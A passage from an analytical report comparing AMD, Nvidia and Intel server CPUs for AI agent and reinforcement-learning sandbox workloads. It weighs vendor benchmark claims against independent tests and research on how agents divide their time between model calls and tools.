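These comparisons are inexact because the benchmark versions contain different programs and the results also depend on the compiler. Nvidia measured 898 for a server with two EPYC 9755s, while SPEC lists an official score of 985 for such a server. ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* put the gap at about 16% and explained that Arm chip makers usually test with GCC, while AMD and Intel submit results from more specialised compilers. That difference should have helped the EPYC 9965 in the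 calculation above, but the chip still came out only slightly ahead. AMD therefore probably underestimated Vera's performance on this sort of work by scaling up Grace's results.

Neither the 925 nor the 2,070 is an official SPEC result. Tom's Hardware wrote that such "estimated" scores come from real test runs that the companies have not submitted for review. In its endnotes, however, AMD describes its scores as preliminary estimates based on "engineering projections". AMD's *SPEC CPU 2026 and the Value of Open, Trusted Performance Measurement* praised compliant results because customers can inspect what was measured and how, but the company's comparison with Vera does not meet that standard yet.

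### Speed per core and memory

AMD also challenged Nvidia on the speed of individual cores, using a 96-core version of Venice with a higher clock rate. Its estimates of the lead over Vera have varied widely. In June, AMD put it at 11% per core, while the endnotes to the July slides give 70% on SPECrate 2017 and about 20% on SPECrate 2026.

The 20% figure deserves the most weight, because AMD used Nvidia's own score for Vera and the same compiler for both chips. For the 70% figure, AMD used its own compiler for Venice and an older version of GCC for Vera, and the resulting Vera score matches the estimate AMD had made from Grace. However, AMD said it used a 600-watt, 96-core chip for the 20% figure, and Tom's Hardware noticed that the Venice range includes no such model. The closest is rated at 500 watts.

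If AMD's figure is right, x86 buyers can get cores that are faster than Vera's when every core is busy. At 600 watts per chip, AMD's fast Venice scores 1.01 SPECrate points per rated watt, nearly the same as Vera's 1.03. The 256-core Venice scores 1.7. However, SPECrate measures a fully loaded server, so these figures do not show how quickly one core finishes a single job while the others are idle.

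Venice also weakens Nvidia's argument about memory bandwidth, which looked strong against the x86 chips of 2024. With its fastest memory, Venice reaches 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with Vera's 1.2. The 96-core model has about 17 gigabytes per second per core, more than Vera's 13.6. Vera still has a clear lead per core over AMD's dense 256-core model, which has only about 6.4.

Another AMD chip, Verano, may be a closer match for Vera. AMD plans to release it in the second half of 2027, with up to 72 cores and the same type of low-power memory that Nvidia uses. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core Epyc 9996 'Venice' claims up to a 3.4x jump* called Verano the most direct competitor to Vera.

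### AMD's replay of agent sessions

One of AMD's July tests came much closer to real sandbox work than anything in its June model. AMD gave a leading AI model a set of tasks and recorded the commands it issued, which included searching files, compressing data and editing images. AMD then replayed those commands on different CPUs without the AI model. It ran five types of session side by side and kept adding sessions until the server's total output stopped rising.

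The 256-core EPYC 9996 did 2.5 times as much work as the Xeon 6980P and 1.8 times as much as Graviton5, Amazon's 192-core Arm chip. AMD did not include Vera in the comparison. Graviton5 did 8% more work than AMD's own 128-core EPYC 9755, according to the scores that Tom's Hardware reproduced. Arm chips can evidently run these commands well, so AMD's result supports the argument for many cores more than the one for x86.

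The engineers added sessions until the server was full, so the test measured capacity. AMD did not report how long each session took. A server could score well while making every programmer wait longer, which is the outcome Nvidia warns about.

### What AMD means by "agents per watt"

AMD also advertises its new chips as supporting the most agents "per watt, per dollar, and per rack". It ran no agents to get these figures, but estimated the number of agents from the number of threads, as described in the footnotes to its *World's Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic AI Era*.

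Agents per watt is a chip's thread count divided by its power. The EPYC 9956, a lower-power version of the 256-core Venice, can run 512 threads and has a rated power of 400 watts, or 1.28 threads per watt. Vera runs 176 threads at 450 watts, or 0.39 threads per watt, which gives AMD a lead of 3.3 times. But operators can also set Vera to 250 watts. With the same 176 threads, it would cut AMD's lead to 1.8 times while doing less work, so the measure is not much use for choosing a chip.

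AMD's claim about agents per dollar leaves Vera out entirely, because Nvidia has not published a price. AMD lists the EPYC 9996 at $14,904.

AMD's comparison of complete racks is also problematic because the result depends on which manufacturer's rack it uses. AMD estimates that Nvidia's rack of 256 Veras uses 185 kilowatts, including memory, other components and electrical losses. It compares this with two racks that use the low-power Venice. Supermicro's has 43,008 cores and uses 137 kilowatts, while Gigabyte's has 49,152 cores and uses 269 kilowatts. By these figures, the Supermicro rack has 2.57 times as many cores per watt as Nvidia's, and the Gigabyte rack has 1.50 times as many, although both use the same AMD processor.

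The Supermicro figures also seem to contain a mistake. AMD lists 144 processors, but 43,008 cores would require 168. If 144 is correct, the rack has 36,864 cores and the advantage falls to about 2.2 times.

These racks are also much larger than the 100-kilowatt ones in AMD's June model. AMD's June post compared core counts for both kinds of rack. A full liquid-cooled rack held 27,000 EPYC cores, about 20% more than the 22,500 in Nvidia's. The same EPYC chip led by 86% in cores in the power-limited model. AMD cautioned that sandboxes and cores "aren't directly equivalent".

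### Intel's Xeon 6+ rack

At Computex on 2 June, Intel (2026) announced the availability of Xeon 6+, a line of server chips built from small "efficient" cores, and described a liquid-cooled rack with 36,864 of these cores. The servers fill 32 of the rack's standard slots and use about 100 kilowatts. Futurum Group's *Intel's COMPUTEX Keynote Reframes an Iconic Company as a Silicon-to-Systems AI Lab* calculates that the rack holds 128 processors with 288 cores each.

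Intel called this "the highest agent density available" and said that customers could add it without a disruptive redesign of their data centres. The rack has 64% more cores than Nvidia's Vera CPU Rack. It also appears to use less power than the 185 kilowatts AMD estimates for the Vera rack, though Intel and AMD may not have counted the same components.

The Vera rack moves ahead if agents are counted by thread, as AMD counts them. Intel's efficient cores run one thread each and Vera's can run two, so the Vera rack has 45,056 threads to Intel's 36,864. Intel would still have about 50% more threads per kilowatt on these power figures. Core and thread counts don't measure how much work either rack gets done, and Intel's announcement did not include a measurement of that.

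Other evidence suggests that Intel's chip is good but not exceptional in total output. Intel claims that its top Xeon 6+ is 30% faster per thread than AMD's EPYC 9965, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6+ 'Clearwater Forest' puts 18A in the data center*. But Intel's chip has 288 threads and AMD's has 384, so if the 30% holds when every thread is busy, the two do about the same amount of work. ServeTheHome likewise found that Intel's 2026 chip was not beating AMD's 2024 chip in the official SPECrate 2026 results.

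Even so, AMD's June model would have been a better test if it had included this chip. AMD was making a case about dense racks, but it used the 128-core Xeon 6980P to represent Intel a week after Intel had presented a processor with more than twice as many cores.

### Nvidia's 100-megawatt comparison

Nvidia responded on power in November, when Coutand reported its comparison of Vera with two x86 chips for a 100-megawatt data centre. Nvidia found that Vera could run 1.6 times as many agents per watt as "the fastest x86 CPU", and that its agents ran twice as fast as those on the most energy-efficient x86 chip.

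Coutand did not name the x86 chips in the text, or explain what the agents were doing or how Nvidia determined the power. By November, "the fastest x86 CPU" could have meant the 96-core Venice or a fast EPYC from 2024. AMD estimates that Vera and the 96-core Venice do almost the same work per watt, so a lead of 1.6 times over that Venice would conflict with AMD's figures. A similar lead over an older EPYC would be easier to believe, but less relevant to a customer choosing between new servers.

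The two figures also measure different things. Nvidia compared Vera with the fastest x86 chip by giving a number for agents per watt, and described Vera's speed only as "industry-leading". For the most efficient x86 chip, it gave a number for speed and described Vera's efficiency only as "leading". Each comparison therefore lacks a number for the x86 chip's strongest point. The important missing figure is how many agents per watt the most efficient x86 chip can run, because AMD and Intel base their whole case on it.

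### How both sides can claim to win

A customer who chose the 256-core Venice for its extra cores would give up some speed per core. Its SPECrate 2026 score works out to about 4.0 points per core, compared with 5.3 for Vera. If these scores predict the speed of the online shop's tests, a test run that takes 40 seconds on a Vera core would take about 52 seconds on a fully loaded Venice core.

An operator with enough electricity for 100 Vera servers could instead run 71 Venice servers, according to AMD's power estimates. If each core handles one test run at a time, the two fleets would compare as follows.

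| | Vera | 256-core Venice |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 100 | 71 |
| Cores | 17,600 | 36,352 |
| Time for one test run | 40 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Test runs finished per hour | 1.6 million | 2.5 million |

Tests finish sooner on Nvidia's Vera CPUs, but AMD's Venice CPUs complete about 59% more of them with the same electricity. For a programmer whose agent runs the tests ten times, the Venice fleet adds two minutes. People who watch an agent work will notice the delay, but those who leave it to work overnight won't, so its importance depends on what service the operator sells.

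Training is harder to judge. The large number of test runs favours having more cores, but slower cores could make more runs finish too late for the model's next update. A developer would need to know how many of its runs come close to that deadline, and SpaceXAI has not published such figures. Mike Nicolls mentioned work per watt when he explained the choice of Vera, but by AMD's numbers the dense Venice has the advantage on that measure.

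The example also depends on SPECrate scores predicting sandbox performance well. Coutand cited a test in which Modal, a cloud company, measured up to twice as much sandbox throughput per core on Vera as on comparable x86 hardware. AMD estimates that Venice has about 2.1 times as many cores as Vera within the same power budget. If Modal's best result also applied to Venice, the two chips would do nearly the same sandbox work per watt. This is weak evidence for parity, because Nvidia selected the result for its own post and the x86 hardware may not have been Venice. Still, it shows that AMD's lead could be considerably smaller on sandbox work, which matters most here.

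No independent measurement of power appears to be public for Vera and Venice running the same agents. AMD relied on rated limits and its own estimates of the other components. A rated limit shows roughly how much power a busy processor may use, but a server full of sandboxes waiting for replies from a model uses much less. A more useful test would independently measure the whole server's electricity use and the time each agent takes to finish.

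## How much of an agent's time depends on the CPU

Nvidia, AMD and Intel all assume that agents create a lot of work for CPUs. Since late 2025, several research groups have measured how agents divide their time between calling a model and running tools. Tools took from about a tenth to nearly nine tenths of the time, depending mostly on the task. A faster CPU shortens only part of that time, because a tool call can also involve waiting for a website, a disk or a person.

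### Measured shares

The highest figures come from agents that search large document collections. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five agents on two computers, one with an Intel Xeon CPU and a mid-range Nvidia GPU, the other with Nvidia's Grace CPU and a faster H200 GPU. An agent that answered questions from a 115-gigabyte collection spent 81 to 89% of its time on the search, which ran on the CPU. An agent that solved maths problems with an online calculator spent 77 to 88% of its time running the model.

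Their coding agent fell in between. Running commands and Python code took 25% or 38% of its time on the first computer, depending on the benchmark, and up to 65% on the second. Raj and colleagues attribute the increase to the H200, which finished the model calls sooner. Nvidia likewise says that CPU speed matters more with each generation of GPUs. However, the CPUs differed too, so Grace may have run some of the code more slowly. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models usually take longer to reply, which lowers the share of time spent on tools.

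Kundu, who works at Intel, also contributed to a study with much lower figures, *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026). The study ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two open models of about 30 billion parameters. On GAIA, a set of general research questions, tools took up to 28.7% of the time because of web searches and page downloads.

*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates the time agents spent on local tools from the time they spent waiting for outside web services. Local tools took 62% of the time when agents searched documents, 39% when they wrote code and 10.5% when they searched the web. The web-search agents spent another 49% of their time waiting for web services.

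The software framework that runs an agent affects the share of time spent on tools, even when the tasks are identical. Hong (2026), in *AgentLens*, gave the same eleven coding tasks to ten frameworks and found that tools took 22 to 43% of the time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, timed 144 coding tasks and found that starting the sandbox and the agent took 31 to 48% of the time, more than the tools did.

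| Study | Agents | Hardware and model | Share of time in tools | Affiliations or funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Five, including document search and coding | Intel Xeon or Nvidia Grace; small local models | Document search 81–89%, coding 25–65% | Georgia Tech and Intel |
| Yuan and colleagues | Claude Code on five benchmarks | Intel Xeon, two Nvidia H100 GPUs; small local models | Up to 28.7% on GAIA | University of Illinois, Gimlet Labs and Intel |
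| Choi and colleagues | Document search, web search, coding | AMD EPYC; Gemini 3 Flash over the internet | 62%, 10.5% and 39%, local tools only | Funding from Microsoft Research Asia and the Korean state |
| Hong | Ten coding frameworks | Four Intel Xeons; DeepSeek over the internet | 22–43% | None stated |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Code on coding tasks | Intel desktop chip; one remote and one local model | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for start-up | Three US universities |

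In all these benchmarks, an agent works alone on one well-defined problem. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) instead covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their own work. Tools took 59.8% of the total time the agents spent responding to requests, a higher share than in most of the coding benchmarks.

Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time. The median request involved 28.8 seconds of model time and only 0.3 seconds of tool time. No CPU can shorten some of the long calls, such as a question to the developer or a job that the agent hands to a second agent with its own model calls. In the Codex sessions, nearly 90% of the tool time that Codex itself recorded was spent in a tool that agents mostly use to wait for a command they started earlier.

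### Computing and waiting

Hong measured how much of a tool call is computation by dividing the call's CPU time by its duration. A ratio of 1.0 means one core was busy throughout, and a higher ratio means several cores were working. The median was between 1.0 and 1.4 in most of the frameworks, so a typical local tool call keeps a core busy.

But a median gives a three-millisecond file search the same weight as a long installation, and the long calls take up most of the time. In Hong's figures for pip, the program that installs Python packages, a successful installation typically lasted about four seconds and used about one second of CPU time. If those figures describe the same sort of call, the core was idle for about three quarters of the installation, presumably while the program waited for downloads and the disk.

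Disk speed can also limit a server that runs many agents. Choi and colleagues ran BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, at increasing request rates. Even at one request every two seconds, the agents wrote about 200 megabytes per second to a disk that could handle at most 207. At twelve times that request rate, each task took 6.4 times as long, and the cores increasingly waited for the disk.

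Web research depends on other people's servers. In tests in *SPORK* (2026), tools took 37% of the agent's time on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. The median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

Some of the time agents spend using tools depends on GPUs. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Alibaba and ByteDance, examined ten applications and found that work outside the language model took at least as much time as the model in five of them. One of the ten, an agent that carries out machine-learning research, spent 90% of its time running experiments, many of them on GPUs. Another, which operated a desktop computer through its screen, spent over 70% of its time in the sandbox. A faster CPU would probably help the desktop agent much more than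 the research agent.

### What a faster CPU would save

Suppose a new CPU made all of an agent's tool work 1.8 times as fast, the maximum speedup Nvidia claimed in its August release. Amdahl's law then gives the following results for a task that used to take 100 seconds.

| Share of time in tools | New total | Speed-up of the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91 seconds | 1.10 times |
| 50% | 78 seconds | 1.29 times |
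| 80% | 64 seconds | 1.55 times |

Given the shares that Choi and colleagues measured, web search tasks would run 1.05 times as fast overall, coding tasks 1.21 times and document search tasks 1.38 times. These are upper limits because all local tool time is counted as computation.

*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far actual performance falls short of the ideal. The team, at Brown University, recorded a model's replies while it worked on 39 command-line tasks, then replayed them on a desktop Intel chip at different settings, so every run contained the same tool calls. The team subtracted the simulated time of the model calls, leaving the time spent on tools, orchestration and any waiting in between.

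Raising the clock rate from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, or 2.2 times, made that remainder only 1.15 times as fast for a single agent and 1.34 times as fast for eight agents on eight cores. By Amdahl's law, these gains imply that about a quarter of that time scales with the clock rate for one agent, and nearly half for eight.

If the same proportions held for an agent that spends half its time outside the model, a CPU that computed 1.8 times as fast would make the whole task 1.06 to 1.12 times as fast, well below the 1.29 in the table. This estimate is rough because a higher clock rate does not speed up main memory or the cores' shared cache, whereas Nvidia designed Vera to do more in each cycle and move data faster.

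In the same experiments, going from one core to four made a single agent at most 5% faster, which supports Nvidia's point that extra cores do little for one agent working alone. But doubling the speed of the memory changed the median time by only about 1%. This weakens Nvidia's case, because it suggests that a single coding agent needs little of Vera's bandwidth. The experiments used a desktop chip with eight agents, so they cannot show what thousands of sandboxes need together.

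Extra cores can shorten an individual user's wait much more when requests would otherwise have to queue for them. Choi and colleagues sent their server a new request every two seconds and increased the cores available for tools from two to eight. Document searches finished 13 times as fast, coding tasks 1.88 times as fast and web searches 1.04 times as fast.

For coding, the gain from the extra cores fell from 1.88 times to 1.09 times when the team made the model's replies take three times as long, because fewer agents needed a core at the same moment. Operators who buy faster GPUs will therefore probably also need faster CPU cores, more of them, or both.

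Zheng and colleagues found that coding agents used an average of 8 to 13% of one CPU core over a whole task. One core could in principle serve 7 to 13 agents if they never needed it at the same time. The researchers estimated that their test machine would run out of memory before CPU capacity, because an agent's sandbox could briefly need 2 to 4 gigabytes while running tests. Vera supports up to about 17 gigabytes of memory per core, enough for four to eight such sandboxes at their peak.

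### When slow tools leave a GPU idle

When a company serves many users, a slow tool seldom leaves a GPU idle, because the GPU can process other requests in the meantime. The main drawback is that the paused agent's key-value cache takes up GPU memory.

Chang and colleagues measured these caches at up to 11 gigabytes for one Claude Code session, so an 80-gigabyte GPU could hold seven caches of that size if it stored nothing else.

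Operators can free GPU memory by moving some caches to the CPU's memory. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Idleness is Relative* that timing these moves is difficult, because many tool calls finish before a long context could be moved out and back. Their scheduler, MORI, ranks agents by how much of their recent time they spent waiting. It keeps the busiest agents' caches in GPU memory, moves the next group's to CPU memory, and drops the rest. On recorded coding sessions under heavy load, MORI processed 64% more work on average than the best alternative the team tested.

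This result confirms Nvidia's claim that paused agents take up GPU capacity, but it offers less support for faster cores. The long pauses made up 99% of all waiting time in those sessions, and they included time when the agent was waiting for a person. The CPU helped by providing memory, which favours a host CPU with plenty of memory and a fast link to the GPU, as in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. The result is little evidence for or against putting CPUs in racks of their own.

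Reinforcement learning can leave GPUs idle. In synchronous training, the model makes a batch of attempts, and the training software updates it only after they all finish. If 127 of 128 attempts take five minutes and the last takes eight, much of the hardware is idle for three minutes.

In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba timed the parts of such a training step for a small coding model on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs. A step took 366 seconds on average. Generating the model's output took 54% of that, updating the model 23%, starting the sandboxes 15%, and everything else about 8%. If a new CPU made the sandbox start-up and the last 8% run 1.8 times as fast, the whole step would run about 1.11 times as fast.

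Failures caused far longer delays. When some sandboxes failed to start in time, the average step took 513 seconds, and start-up took 78% of the time spent on attempts. This happened in about one in ten steps of Alibaba's own training. The slow starts came mainly from many sandboxes downloading their software images over the same network at once, and from competition for processors and disks. Faster cores address only the competition for processors.

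The slowest attempt may also be slow for reasons unrelated to tools. *TIDE* (2026) reports that idle and poorly used GPUs waste 17 to 40% of GPU hours in each step of synchronous training on maths problems and database queries. A slow attempt at a maths problem is usually just a long answer, which the model generates on the GPU. Idle GPUs in training are therefore weak evidence of a slow CPU unless the developer knows what delayed the last attempts.

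### Software alternatives

Operators can remove much of this waiting without buying a new processor, most simply by starting sandboxes before agents need them. Zheng and colleagues found that start-up took 31 to 48% of task time, mostly because the container software had to adjust file ownership in images of several gigabytes. Eliminating start-up would make those tasks 1.45 to 1.92 times as fast. A CPU that ran both the start-up and the tools 1.8 times as fast would make the tasks about 1.32 to 1.36 times as fast.

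*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of running sandboxes and reports that the slowest took more than a hundred times as long to start as the fastest, though the gap was much smaller for heavier jobs. *Firepool* (2026) reports that a new environment at LinkedIn took 20 to 35 seconds to start even with its software already on the machine. When eight started together on one machine, the time rose from about 20 seconds to nearly 50.

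Some newer systems try to predict what an agent will need. *Readie* (2026) describes one that copies each sandbox from a snapshot with the likely software libraries already in memory. This cut both start-up and total time in a test on 15,000 scripts. *SpecBox* (2026) describes one that starts the most likely sandbox while the model is still writing its request. The tool itself still takes as long to run, so these methods help short jobs most.

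Agents can also make several tool calls at once. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents in their sessions averaged only 1.2 tool calls per model reply, which leaves room for more. If the programmer's agent in the online shop needs to read four files, requesting them together saves three model calls. Another method is to guess the next tool call and run it early. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) reports that this increased a model server's output by up to 196 tokens (fragments of words) per second with 32 agents. Wrong guesses waste CPU work, so the method suits operators with spare cores.

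Caching removes some calls altogether. Chang and colleagues found that users of one search application often sent the same queries, and that caching the results saved 19.3% of total search time. A faster processor could not have saved that time, because it was spent on outside services.

Choi and colleagues got mixed results from a scheduling rule that limited the number of tools running at once to the number of cores. Document searches finished 3.23 times as fast because they stopped competing with each other, but coding tasks took 2.76 times as long because many waited in the queue for no benefit.

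For reinforcement learning, the main remedy is asynchronous training, in which the software updates the model with finished attempts while the others continue, so a slow sandbox delays only its own attempt. The table gives measured gains from this method and from a smaller change that keeps training synchronous.

| Source | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Asynchronous training, with each stage on the hardware that suits it | 2.05 times as fast as synchronous training |
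| *Part II* (2025), on the training system ROLL Flash | Training stays synchronous, but GPUs switch to other attempts during tool calls | Coding: 10.22 hours cut to 8.32. Household tasks in a text game: 13.37 hours cut to 8.44 |
| *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) | Asynchronous training on shared GPUs | About twice as fast as synchronous training |

These gains are larger than the 1.11-fold speedup that a faster CPU might bring to the training step Gao and colleagues measured, although the models and tasks differ. Developers are already using asynchronous training. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model of the same name, gives "severe GPU idle time" as the reason for training it asynchronously.

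In asynchronous training, the software may have updated the model several times by the time a slow attempt finishes, so the attempt shows how an older version behaved. Learning from too many outdated attempts can make training unstable, so developers limit how old an attempt may be. Asynchronous training also doesn't balance the workload by itself. *PEARL* (2026) describes an experiment in which attempts at coding tasks still took 81.8% of the running time with four times as many GPUs assigned to them as to updating the model. With that kind of imbalance, the GPUs that update the model still wait even when training is asynchronous.

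Once a developer has made this change, the number of attempts finished per hour matters more than the speed of each attempt. That favours AMD and Intel, whose chips offer more cores. Faster cores still help somewhat, because an attempt that finishes sooner is less out of date when the model learns from it.

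## What tests show about Vera's speed

Nvidia's August claim of "up to 1.8x" faster task completion left out detail, much of which the company has published elsewhere. The figure compares single cores running a few chosen programs. Testers outside Nvidia have since found that Vera is very fast, but its lead over AMD's best 2024 processors is often much smaller than 1.8x.

### Where the 1.8x figure comes from

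On its Vera CPU Rack page, Nvidia claims a speed advantage of "up to 1.8x" in compiling code, running Python tools and analysing software, all of which agents do on a CPU. It doesn't name the rival chips, calling them only "leading x86 CPUs". Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* identifies the baseline as a 128-core AMD EPYC from the 2024 generation, code-named Turin, and the test as SPEC CPU 2026, the suite that includes SPECrate. It also reports a 1.6x lead on chip-design software.

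Nvidia published these scores with its white paper on 21 July. Quartz (2026) called them unofficial and identified the AMD chip as the EPYC 9755, with two processors in each server. ServeTheHome added that the Vera server was a pre-production model, and that Nvidia had picked favourable data, as chip makers usually do.

Nvidia has also described the 1.8x as a measure of sustained performance per core, and a lead per core can be much larger than a lead per server. In Nvidia's tests on the full SPECrate 2026 suite, two Veras scored only 3% more than two EPYC 9755s. But the Vera server has 176 cores and the EPYC server has 256, so Vera scored about 50% more per core. Nvidia also advertises a general 50% lead over x86, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* interprets as performance per thread on a fully loaded chip.

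By the same arithmetic, a chip that is 1.8 times as fast per core is about 1.24 times as fast overall. A company that replaced each 128-core EPYC with one Vera would get at most roughly 24% more of this work done.

The choice of rival chip also helps Nvidia. AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F divides its power and memory among half as many cores as the chip tested, and would have been harder to beat on speed per core. The processor site XPU.pub (2026) described a similar Nvidia figure, 1.7 times on coding-related parts of SPEC CPU 2026, as a cherry-picked comparison with a high-density EPYC.

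Cozma and Lam objected to Nvidia's use of the benchmark itself. They wrote that "four SPEC components become 'agentic benchmarks'" in the white paper. Nvidia's choice is partly reasonable, because coding agents compile programs and run Python. But a SPEC component is a fixed program with fixed input. It doesn't start a sandbox, download packages or wait for a model to reply, which take up much of a real agent's time. Nvidia also selected the four from a longer list, and its lead per core is larger on them than on the full suite.

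They also criticized a chart on reinforcement learning, calling it "an unlabeled pictogram" that Nvidia had turned into a 1.8x result. The chart does not show which x86 chip Nvidia used, what the model was learning, or whether the 1.8x applies to a core, a chip or a whole training run.

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, measured 30% more reinforcement-learning sandbox throughput per CPU on Vera than on x86 alternatives, according to Futurum Group. If those alternatives had 128 cores, Vera's throughput per core would be about 1.9 times theirs. Prime Intellect and Nvidia may therefore have found similar results, with Nvidia advertising the larger, per-core figure.

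Nvidia has given several other speedup figures for Vera. It earlier claimed 1.5 times the "agentic sandbox" performance of an x86 chip. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia had not named the chip. A slide about the Olympus core promised "2X performance" without a baseline. HotHardware's reporter asked for one and was told "today's x86 server processors", according to *NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed*.

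### Phoronix's day at Nvidia's headquarters

Michael Larabel of Phoronix ran the first outside tests in May 2026, when Nvidia invited him to its offices in Santa Clara and gave him one day with a pre-production system. Cozma and Lam wrote that Nvidia decided which kinds of program he could run and did not let him monitor clock rates or power.

The tests included compiling code, encoding video, compressing files, and running Python, Java and databases. By the geometric mean of all the results, Vera was 10% ahead of the EPYC 9575F, 55% ahead of Intel's Xeon 6980P and 63% ahead of Grace, the figure that AMD used in its rack model.

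A few large wins raised Vera's average. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* singled out wins in a Java benchmark, the ClickHouse database and a mathematical routine written in Lua. In most of the tests Vera did not finish first, though it came close to the EPYC systems, some of which had two processors.

The compilation results are the most useful for judging Nvidia's 1.8x claim because compiling is one of the three jobs it covers. When building the Linux kernel, Vera had the best result per core of any server chip, by what Tom's Hardware called "a decent little margin". AMD's EPYC 9575F did better per core when compiling gem5, a program that simulates computer hardware. So for this kind of work, AMD already had a chip in 2024 with cores about as fast as Vera's.

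Nvidia wrote that the tests centred on work relevant to agents. Larabel called them a "small subset" of what he normally runs, but they were standard tests that he already used on other servers and that others can repeat. Nvidia's control over the selection probably helped Vera, but nothing suggests that the individual results are wrong. Cozma and Lam, who were scathing about the white paper, thought Larabel's results ruled out the idea that Nvidia's charts were "all fantasy".

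### Scientific programs

Phoronix tested Vera again in October, this time on scientific computing. The Russian technology site ServerNews reported on the tests in *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026). They compared a two-processor Vera server with two-processor servers using the EPYC 9575F, the EPYC 9755 and the Xeon 6980P. The programs included OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids, and WRF, which forecasts weather.

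Vera had the highest geometric mean, even though two rivals had 256 cores per server to its 176. Its cores peaked at 3.2 to 3.3 gigahertz, while the EPYC 9575F reached 5.0. Vera's Olympus cores evidently do much more work per cycle, as Nvidia designed them to. The memory also helped, since Vera did best in programs that need high bandwidth.

Phoronix could also measure power this time. The two Veras used 842 watts on average, about the same as two EPYC 9755s and slightly less than two EPYC 9575Fs. The Xeons used close to a kilowatt. Vera therefore did the most work for the electricity it used in these tests, which counts against AMD and Intel's argument about efficiency. The result doesn't settle that argument, because the tests left out AMD's dense 192-core EPYC and Venice, the chips AMD relies on most, and because weather models load memory far more heavily than a typical sandbox does.

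A more detailed University of Bristol study from November, *NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026), compared one Vera with Nvidia's Grace, AMD's 96-core EPYC 9R45 and Intel's 96-core Xeon 6975P-C. The team rented the AMD and Intel chips, which are versions made for cloud companies, from Amazon. Nvidia provided an engineering sample of Vera and invited the team to its headquarters, but the researchers chose the programs and reported the ones on which Vera lost.

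Vera was 2.13 times as fast as Grace on a set of NASA benchmarks, 2.41 times as fast on four small programs that imitate larger scientific codes, and 1.89 times as fast on six full applications. On those applications, the Xeon was 1.72 times as fast as Grace, so Vera's overall lead over the Xeon was only about 10%.

Vera's clearest advantage was memory bandwidth. It sustained 1,088 gigabytes per second, or 89% of its theoretical peak, compared with 553 for the Xeon and 332 for the EPYC. The EPYC figure is low for its generation, which has a peak of 614 with a full set of fast memory. Amazon's server may have had slower or fewer memory modules, in which case the comparison understates the EPYC's potential bandwidth.

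Vera was slower on programs that consist mostly of arithmetic. The EPYC was 2.38 times as fast on miniBUDE, which tests how molecules fit together, and the Xeon was 1.65 times as fast on GROMACS, which simulates the movement of proteins. Vera's vector units handle 128 bits at a time and the EPYC's handle 512, so Vera needs many more instructions for the same calculation. The difference would seldom matter for most coding agents. It might matter for an agent that runs heavy numerical simulations on a CPU, though its owner could often move that work to a GPU.

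Moore and colleagues also checked some of Nvidia's claims about the design:

- **Communication between cores.** The slowest pair of Vera cores took 77 nanoseconds to exchange data. On the EPYC, cores on the same chiplet took about 27, and cores on different chiplets took between 130 and 244. Nvidia's "chiplet tax" is real on this AMD chip, at least for programs that share data widely.
- **Memory delay.** Nvidia claims that Vera's peak memory latency, the wait for a piece of data, is 40% lower than on x86. In the Bristol test, Vera had the longest wait of the four chips once the data was too large for the caches. Nvidia's figure probably refers to a heavily loaded memory system, and the Bristol team timed one chain of lookups at a time.
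- **Two threads per core.** Spatial multithreading made the scientific applications 1.11 times as fast on average. Intel's Hyper-Threading gave 1.05 times in the applications that it helped. But one of the NASA benchmarks ran at only 0.61 times its normal speed with two threads per core, because the threads competed for the same caches.

The last result qualifies Nvidia's claim that its design prevents interference. Each thread has its own share of the execution units, but two sandboxes on one core can still push each other's data out of the cache.

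### Tom's Hardware's own benchmarks

On 30 October, Tom's Hardware published *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center*, which compared a standalone Vera with Intel's Granite Rapids and AMD's Turin chips. The tests covered a wider range of work than the scientific benchmarks, including Python, compression, Java, databases and video encoding. Tom's Hardware reported that Vera had the best Python results and "unmatched memory bandwidth". The Python results matter most for agents, since so many of them write and run Python.

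The reviewer, Jake Roach, concluded that Nvidia's claims "aren't full of hot air". He also pointed out that no standard benchmark yet measures the CPU's part in an agent's whole task. Python speed is a good sign that agents will run well on Vera, but Python tests don't measure sandbox start-up, disk access or the effect of running thousands of agents together.

### Tests by companies that run agents

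Some Nvidia customers have tested those missing parts. Their work resembles SpaceXAI's more than weather forecasting does, but they depend on Nvidia for early hardware, and Nvidia promotes their results.

DeepInfra, a cloud company that runs AI models and agents for other businesses, published the most complete account. It recorded traffic from one of its own agents and replayed it on four processors, so that differences in a model's replies could not affect the results. It gave the agent 20 cores on each chip and one thread per core. The table shows how long one orchestration step took, first in an ordinary container and then in a microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates untrusted code more strongly than a container does.

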